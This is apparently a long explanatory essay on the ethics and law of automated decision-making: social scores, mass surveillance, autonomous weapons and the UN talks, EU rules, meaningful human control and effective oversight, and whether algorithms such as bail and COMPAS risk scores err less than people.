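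Suppose a woman parks badly and quarrels with her neighbours. The neighbours may reasonably avoid her, and the city may fine her for the parking. But if a school rejects her son because of a score based on both facts, he loses his place for a reason unrelated to education. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the principle violated here "contextual integrity". People reveal information under the expectations of a particular setting, as a patient does to a doctor, and moving it into a setting with different expectations wrongs them. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued similarly that in a fair society, success in one area should not bring success in all the others, so that someone who does badly at work can still be a respected neighbour.

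A general score takes away that second chance. It can also make one failure cause the next, as when a tenant loses a job, pays the rent late, drops in the ratings and then cannot find another flat. Making the score more accurate does not help, because the woman really did park badly. An explanation does not help either, since the school could tell her exactly why it turned her son down.

However, some judgements made in one setting should count in another. A bus company hiring a driver should know about his conviction for drunk driving, even if he was on holiday at the time. Insurers in the United States also use credit records to set premiums, on the grounds that people with poor credit make more claims. They would say that anything that predicts claims is relevant. But a credit record only places a customer in a group that claims more on average, whereas the conviction is evidence of how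 the driver himself behaves. Many cases fall between the two. The argument justifies refusing to build an all-purpose score, but an engineer asked to add one outside source of data to a narrow score will have to consider how that source relates to the decision.

### Mass surveillance

People who think they may be watched tend to avoid things they have a right to do, such as attending a protest or reading about an extremist group. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It can happen even if the watchers punish no one and never look at the footage. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Visits fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was monitoring, and the longer-term trend changed as well. Page counts cannot show why any particular reader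 stayed away, but the timing is consistent with a chilling effect on lawful reading.

When someone keeps quiet, other people lose too. A journalist whose source is afraid to call has no story to print, and voters then know less about their government. People who say they have nothing to hide may be right, but they may still depend on others who do.

The other harm is a shift of power to whoever holds the data. In the 1960s the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with an anonymous letter, which he took as urging him to kill himself. The recordings were useful as a threat because they were accurate. Bugging took agents, equipment and time, so the FBI could bug only a limited number of people. Software that recognises faces and transcribes calls removes much of that limit. An agency can record everybody first and decide later whom to use the records against,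 and a future government with worse intentions will inherit them.

The objection is to collecting footage of everyone, and it does not extend to tapping one suspect's phone with a judge's permission. Police forces that favour wider collection reply that they often do not know who the suspects are until after an attack, when old footage can identify them. Refusing to build the system means giving up that real benefit. The case for refusing is that nobody can promise the footage will be used only for this purpose, and people who fear other uses will already have changed their behaviour.

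### Pledges by researchers and bans by the EU

In 2015 an open letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Nearly 4,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed it, according to Sharkey, along with more than 22,000 other people. The letter mainly warned of an arms race that would make the weapons cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. It asked governments to act but did not commit the signatories to refusing any work.

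In the 2018 pledge, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind both documents, asked people to promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations, including the AI company DeepMind, signed at the start. The pledge has no means of enforcement, and it does not cover software that recommends targets to a human. The two lists of signatures, like the surveys of engineers, do not show how common the view is.

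The European Union has turned some objections into law. Article 5 of its AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, including these:

| Practice | What Article 5 bans | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to the behaviour | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |
| Predicting crime | Estimating a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
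| Building face databases | Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras | No listed exception |
| Reading emotions | Use at work and in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Sorting people by body or face | Inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |
| Live face recognition | Police use in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

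The ban on social scoring closely follows the philosophical argument, including its concern with unrelated contexts, and applies to companies as well as governments. The scope of the ban on predicting crime depends heavily on the word "solely".

A country must pass a law permitting live face recognition before police can use it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. Searching recorded footage for a face falls under the act's milder rules for high-risk systems, not the Article 5 ban. These limits restrain what police do with the cameras, but they do less to stop people from being afraid to speak out, because a protester walking past cannot tell whether the recognition is switched on. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes,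 so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. No protocol deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to them. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that they would probably violate the Martens Clause, which it reads as prohibiting weapons that offend the public conscience.

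Support for restricting autonomous weapons has grown. In 2018, as Sharkey notes, 26 states backed a ban. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a state can want negotiations without wanting a ban.

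The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed that negotiations begin. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count of the countries in favour, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

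The conference did not commit to binding rules on "killer robots", because the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them and the convention needs the agreement of all 128 parties. Instead, it gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) describes negotiators arguing over a handful of words until after four in the morning on 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced them to cancel some formal meetings. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross, in a statement released as the conference closed, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

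The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest rather than ban them. Stop Killer Robots takes much the same position. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could therefore remain legal. Asaro's argument could also allow such a system, because it concerns decisions to take human lives.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Supporters of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions took that route, and the United States and Russia joined neither. Asaro thinks such bans are still worth having. The two treaties have not eliminated the weapons, but he argues that the bans have made them harder to make profitably and harder for armies to use without repercussions.

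## The case for oversight: automate, but keep a person in control

Asaro would let a machine advise a soldier, provided that the soldier decides whether to kill. Supporters of human oversight apply much the same rule to courts, banks and welfare offices. They accept software that sorts, scores and recommends, as long as a person can understand the result, override it and answer for it.

Their case starts from the fact that somebody has to make these decisions. A welfare office with no fraud score still chooses which claimants to investigate, using tip-offs, hunches or a manager's rule of thumb. Software can compare every claim with payroll records overnight and apply the same test to each. But it can use only the records it has. A caseworker can phone a claimant and learn that she missed a deadline because she was in hospital, which the form had no box for. The claimant can also argue with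 the caseworker, and a court can later ask the caseworker to explain the decision.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to divide the work. The program proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set holds a single answer, the program decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people and program together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. The engineer who wanted his insurance software to answer "maybe" for homes near the boundary had a similar idea. However, cases with a single proposed answer still get no human review, so if that answer is wrong, the claimant has to rely on an appeal.

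Critics find it ironic that agencies often buy such software because people make mistakes, then appoint the same people to supervise it. Supporters can reply that these are different skills, and that someone who is bad at ranking ten thousand claims may still be good at noticing an odd one. Experiments on whether overseers do notice have so far had mixed results.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 helped bring the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments liked the phrase, but nobody had worked out in detail what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to turn it into something engineers could design for.

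They argue that being in the loop is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has no information for deciding whether to refuse. A person with real influence over a machine may still misunderstand what it can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it was their own and responded to reasons. A man with agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger outside may know that he ought to help, but he is not to blame if his phobia stops him from acting on that reason. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because she chose that method. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the way its users decide,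 and derive two conditions from this.

They call one condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, across a range of situations, including ones that have not come up. For example, it would detect any children at a target and would not report children who weren't there. If the commander would call off the attack because of the children, the system would hold fire.

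A good test score does not prove that a system meets this condition. One program appeared to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies well, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud score could fail in the same way if past investigators had concentrated on people who moved house often. It might then flag frequent movers and look accurate on old cases, although moving house is no reason to suspect anyone.

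Engineers can also meet the tracking condition by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly might still meet it if the car runs in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Likewise, a weapon that cannot recognise civilians might meet it in a place where there are none, though a commander can be less sure that civilians are absent than a road planner can be that cyclists are.

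The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be acting at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for the crash because of the earlier choice to drink. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

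Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so it is not under meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think Asaro's demand that a person approve each attack is unnecessary in principle, because a commander can exercise control earlier by choosing the weapon, place and time. But they doubt that existing military procedures are enough. Before launching an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it could obey the laws of war in that place, how likely the enemy is to tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off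 in time. A general ordered to consider all this may still be unable to do it. They also agree with Asaro that the robots of 2018 could not be trusted to start attacks unsupervised on a confused battlefield.

A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both of the account's conditions for meaningful human control, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. This may surprise engineers who ask for such control, and control of this kind would have done little to satisfy Wiener. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence, and say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good.

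Their conditions also leave much to settle case by case, including whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. The only person who meets the tracing condition may be a designer the claimant never meets. That may be enough to decide whom to blame, but a woman who has just lost her benefit needs someone who can look at her file this week and change the result.

### What an overseer needs

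Sterz and colleagues focus on the person who does the overseeing. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer can do this only under four conditions.

The overseer needs the power to change what happens. A stop button that does not work does not provide that power, and neither does a procedure in which managers routinely ignore objections. The overseer also needs enough information to recognise a problem and know which action would prevent it, but does not need to know every detail of the software.

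Self-control, the third condition, means being able to choose an action and carry it through. Drunkenness, lack of sleep or the job itself can take it away. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, for example, may be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The employer should then redesign the job before blaming the employee. Finally, the overseer must intend to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software could override it to reject people of colour whom it ranked highly.

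Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. If an agency appoints an uninformed clerk as its overseer, it therefore cannot fairly blame the clerk for what goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues derive these conditions from conceptual argument and deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing decisions in a court require different amounts.

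The way an employer arranges the work can easily spoil an overseer's good intentions. A personnel manager who must both recruit the best candidates and correct unfair rankings may find the two duties conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that overseers are more likely to have the right intentions if they find the work motivating and satisfying. That seems plausible, but Sterz and colleagues also mention people who override a system just to feel needed.

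A judge who sees a high risk score before forming an opinion tends to notice the evidence that fits the score. One remedy is to show the score only after the judge has reached a provisional view. Another is to make people think about the case for a while before they can decide. This seems to help somewhat, but people are less willing to accept a system that requires it.

Employers also directly control two further requirements, time and protection from reprisal. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as undermining both knowledge and power, since an overseer with only a few seconds can't check a warning or, in extreme cases, reach the button. Reprisal can discourage objections too. If staff have to file a report when they override the software but not when they agree with it, agreeing is easier. An overseer who risks being fired for objecting, as the engineer with the "maybe" answer did,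 may learn to keep quiet.

### Credit scores and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation may make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, a contract with the person requires it, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. When the organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person contest the decision, state their view and have a human intervene.

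The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way to avoid the rule, and SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, tried to use it. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, known in court as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about OQ.

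The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). As the National Law Review reports, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank would almost always refuse a loan if the score was too low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because if the bank were treated as the only decision-maker, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

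A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even if an official signs it, and the firm that supplies the score may have duties of its own. The ruling does not define "strongly". A high rate of agreement with the score is not enough to show that caseworkers rely on it strongly, because a caseworker who checks every file and finds that the score is usually right will agree with it about as often as one who never checks. To tell them apart, someone has to look at what each examined and what happened when the score was wrong.

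### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches oversight from the design of the system. Article 14 covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that public authorities use to grant, cut or reclaim benefits, and it applies even when a person makes the final decision. The company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, an overseer must be able to:

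- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

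Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these articles, but almost nothing about intentions except the heavy fines that give organisations a reason to comply. They also point out that an overseer needs to understand the input data as well as the output, but the list mentions only the output. Awareness of automation bias is an odd requirement, since a tired caseworker can know about the bias and still accept the score. Neither article mentions a minimum time for each decision, or protection for an overseer who overrides the system more often than a manager would like.

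Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule is sensible because a second person who has not heard the first one's opinion can catch a hasty judgement, though a close resemblance may still fool both. But if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match is most likely to get someone detained. So where Article 5 allows live face recognition, a suspect may be protected by only one person's check.

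None of this binds a benefits agency yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a benefits claimant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

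### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US military's main rule is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense said it also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

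The directive does contain some concrete requirements. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch it off. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon, senior officials must verify that operators and commanders are trained well enough to understand its limits. This training requirement comes close to the tracing condition, and the limits on time and area serve the same purpose as the car's separate lane.

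Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The main exemptions cover supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find the targets, rank them and show them to the operator. A system that gives an operator a long list of targets can therefore avoid the senior review, even if the operator has little time to examine each one. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

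An operator may select a group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", without choosing each tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander's original decision still covers what the drones find.

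The central phrase has no agreed definition. The US told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the phrase flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. This has some merit, since a crew defending its ship against a missile has seconds, while a drone above a city can often wait. But an engineer who hears that a weapon allows "appropriate" judgement learns very little about what the operator will do. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the latest revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

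The rules may change again. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president was directing the armed forces to adopt AI faster. In July, Just Security wrote that a presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09.

Written rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten reported requirements that did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps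 staff apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey suggests that some teams have not yet worked out who will monitor their systems. It does not show that anyone broke the directive, because the sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo.

Exceptions can also weaken a civilian rule. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs to arrest people, impose civil penalties or deny benefits. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer allow even prohibited uses, if the officer documents the reasons and no law or government-wide policy forbids the use.

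### From flag to appeal in a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates these requirements. Its software compares claimants' declared income with payroll records and gives each claim a fraud score. Each month the software flags 800 claims for caseworkers, and the agency adds 200 chosen at random. Because of the random files, caseworkers have less reason to assume that a claim is suspicious just because it reached them. Those files also show how much fraud the software misses.

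| Requirement | Feature of the caseworker's job |
|---|---|
| Power to intervene | He can close a case, correct a record or keep a payment going without a supervisor's signature |
| Information | He sees the records behind the score and a list of the kinds of claim on which it often errs |
| Self-control | He spends only part of each day on these files and can put one aside when he is tired |
| Fitting intentions | His appraisal ignores how much money he saves the agency |
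| Time | He has 90 minutes for an average file, and no payment stops before he decides |
| Protection from reprisal | He writes the same short note whether he agrees or disagrees with the score, and managers cannot punish him for an honest override |
| Tracking | Testers change facts in sample claims to check that the score responds to signs of fraud and ignores irrelevant details |
| Tracing | A named manager has studied the test results, can suspend the software and answers for its use |

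In March, the software flags a cleaner who works for two companies. One of them has paid her February wages late, so the payroll records show more income for March than she declared. Her benefit continues while the caseworker reads her file, at first without seeing the software's score. He notes that her income looks too high, then opens the score and finds that it is based on the same payment. He writes to her and asks her to explain that payment.

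A benefit claimant sends a payslip that gives the date of payment but not the month in which she did the work. The official reviewing her case wrongly concludes that she failed to declare some of her income, even though he has power, information, time and good intentions. The letter reducing her benefit carries his name, gives his reason, mentions the software's part in the case and explains how to appeal.

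Her appeal goes to a reviewer outside the fraud team, who reads her account before the caseworker's note and can reverse his decision. The reviewer phones the employer, confirms that the wages were late and restores the money. The reviewer also corrects the record so the same payment will not trigger another flag in April. A search then finds 30 other claimants with late wages. The manager suspends that part of the software until the supplier fixes it, and caseworkers reopen the 30 files.

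Oversight of this kind is expensive. Reviewing a thousand files a month at 90 minutes each takes 1,500 hours, which is full-time work for 12 caseworkers if each has 125 hours a month to spend on files. Four caseworkers could spend only half an hour on the average file, leaving less time to write to claimants or read their replies. An agency that bought the software to save on staff will be tempted to make that cut. If its caseworkers then confirm almost every flag without checking the file, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the score itself counts as the decision.

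## The case for automating: machines may err less than people

The caseworker in the hypothetical benefits office had power, time and good intentions, and still misread a payslip. Supporters of automation think that engineers who insist on a human decision forget how common such mistakes are. If software would make fewer of them, then requiring a person to decide harms some people whom the software would have judged correctly. This harm gets little attention because people are used to human error and rarely know what a program would have done in the same case.

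The economist Mullainathan describes American criminal justice as inconsistent, often mistaken and unequal in its effects. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and even a single judge varies from day to day. A risk-scoring program normally gives the same record the same score. Testers can also change one fact in a record, such as the defendant's address, to see whether the score changes, which is hard to do with a judge. If they find a fault, the supplier can correct it in every court at once. Until then, the fault affects every court, whereas a prejudiced judge harms only the people who appear before them.

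### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have been testing experts against formulas for decades. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in which both made the same predictions about people's health or behaviour, such as a diagnosis or whether a prisoner would break the terms of parole. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

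Experience did not close the gap between the experts and the formulas. The experts did relatively badly when they had information from an interview, which is awkward for supporters of oversight, who value a caseworker's ability to talk to the claimant. But a caseworker who phones to ask about a missed deadline is collecting a fact that the formula lacked, which is different from forming an impression of someone's character in an interview.

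Only some of the 136 studies concerned crime, and the older research on crime was often poor. Much of it dated from the 1980s or earlier, and some researchers treated a court's decision as a prediction. Viljoen and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, therefore used only studies that directly compared a risk tool with a person judging without one. They registered their methods in advance and found 31 such studies, covering 45,673 judgements. The tools predicted both violence and offences of any kind significantly better than people did.

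A tool can be more accurate than a person and still be wrong most of the time when it predicts violence. According to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*, on average 41% of the people whom such tools rated high risk went on to commit a violent offence. If a court jailed everyone rated high risk, most of those jailed would not have been violent. Low-risk ratings were right 91% of the time, but where nine in ten people would not have been violent, someone who rated everybody low risk would be right 90% of the time.

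The tool that an agency buys may also be worse than the ones in these studies. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tools that police use to predict outcomes such as repeated violence by a partner. Some of the newer, larger tools performed better, but the evidence did not support routine use of most of the tools. An engineer can therefore reasonably ask for proof that a particular score works, even if formulas usually beat experts.

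### Bail in New York

Judges in New York City decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. In the best-known study of these decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program to estimate the risk that a defendant would not come back to court, which state law at the time required judges to consider. The program used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the program rated as the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were arrested again.

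It is harder to show that the program would have done better overall. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then disappears, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have come back. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* suggests that this imbalance may make decision-makers harsher. The missing outcomes also limit what the program can learn. Suppose judges release young men with short records only when a parent comes to court with them. The program has no information about parents, so it might wrongly predict that all young men with short records are safe to release.

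Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing judges. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour they knew, and had the program jail the riskiest of them until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. The strict judges had drawn their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk. By following the program's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many extra people, or a 75.8% larger reduction while jailing the same number.

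In a further simulation covering all defendants, letting the program decide could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the researchers had to estimate how people in jail would have behaved if released. The researchers also assumed that the program's choices would take effect, but a real judge may ignore them.

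The 41.9% figure is a serious problem for anyone who opposes such software in order to protect defendants. If it is right, then of every 1,000 people whom the judges jailed, 419 could have gone home without any increase in missed court dates. But a city that adopts the program could instead keep jailing as many people as before and use the program to reduce crime, and the engineer who builds it has no control over that choice.

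### Arkin's robot soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a similar argument about war. He is convinced that robots could obey the laws of war better than human soldiers, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly on the battlefield. If he is right, replacing soldiers with robots would save civilians, even though the robots would sometimes kill the wrong people.

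Arkin's best reason is that a robot does not need to defend itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast may have to choose between shooting a family and risking a bomb. A robot can hold its fire, because the army loses only a machine if the car explodes. The robot has this advantage even if it recognises civilians no better than soldiers do. However, a remotely controlled robot has it too, so the argument supports removing soldiers from danger more clearly than removing them from the decision. He also worries that distance can make it easy for drone crews on the other side of the world to forget that they are killing people.

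A robot would also feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin thinks this happened partly because people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which he says robots need not do. He expects robots to have better sensors than people, such as radar that penetrates walls, and to combine information faster. Robots working alongside soldiers could report them for breaking the law, and soldiers might behave better with robots present. But automated weapons also make serious mistakes. The Patriot missile defence system has several times mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, as Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka point out in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023).

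Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Very angry troops were about twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat civilians.

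These answers are alarming, but they do not show how often troops killed civilians unlawfully, and no survey of soldiers can show how often a robot would. Arkin admits that "daunting problems" remain. Engineers would have to turn treaties into rules that a machine can apply, make clear who is responsible for the robot, and write software that can tell combatants from civilians. Opponents doubt that anyone can write that software. Arkin (2014) still believed that robots could reduce war crimes, but it was not yet known whether they could obey the law as well as soldiers.

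The survey also suggests that officers could make it clearer to troops that they must not mistreat civilians, which would be cheaper than buying robots. A third of the marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers had made this clear.

Some of Arkin's other evidence arguably counts against him. He cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since doubted the figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, their reluctance presumably saves some lives, and a robot would not share it. Arkin's list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes genocide, punishment and strategic advantage as well as revenge and recklessness. A robot that feels no hatred can still carry out a massacre that a government orders. Arkin wants to build legal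 limits into the machine, but the army that owns it could change them.

Recent wars have not yet shown whether autonomous weapons err less than people. By 2026 autonomous drones and ground robots had become important to Ukraine's defence against Russia. That year, news reports said that target-selection software had helped the United States strike an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time, and there were also reports of civilian casualties. Software that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon, but the reports suggest another problem with counting errors per attack. If a weapon halves the number of civilians killed in each strike but makes strikes so easy that an army carries out three times as many, it kills 50% more civilians.

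### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

Engineers who object to automated decisions because mistakes harm people should welcome software that makes fewer mistakes. But two programs can make the same number of mistakes and harm different people, and a dispute over an American risk score showed how hard it is to agree on a fair distribution of mistakes.

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) accused the tool of bias against black people. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explained that they counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would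 reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 48% of white defendants and 28% of black ones.

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias. The company's defence rested largely on "predictive parity", which means that a flag is equally reliable whichever group the defendant belongs to. ProPublica's own analysis roughly supports this, since 63% of the flagged black defendants and 59% of the flagged white defendants reoffended.

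Among people scored too recently for a two-year follow-up, ProPublica mistakenly kept those who had already reoffended in its data and dropped those who had not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected this, which lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changed the rates of wrongful flags, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But it lowered the share of flagged people who reoffended, so the flags were less reliable than either side had thought.

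ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, while the company counted how many of the people who had been flagged went on to reoffend. A score can pass the company's test and fail ProPublica's even if nobody designed it to favour one group.

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 defendants each, 50% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend. In both groups, the score flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

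| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

A judge can trust a flag equally in both groups. Yet people in group A who would never have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged as such people in group B. Group A contains more reoffenders, so the score has to flag more of its members to catch the same proportion of them. If 40% of flags are wrong in each group, group A gets more wrong flags, and they are spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

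The same relation holds for any score. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. Then:

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

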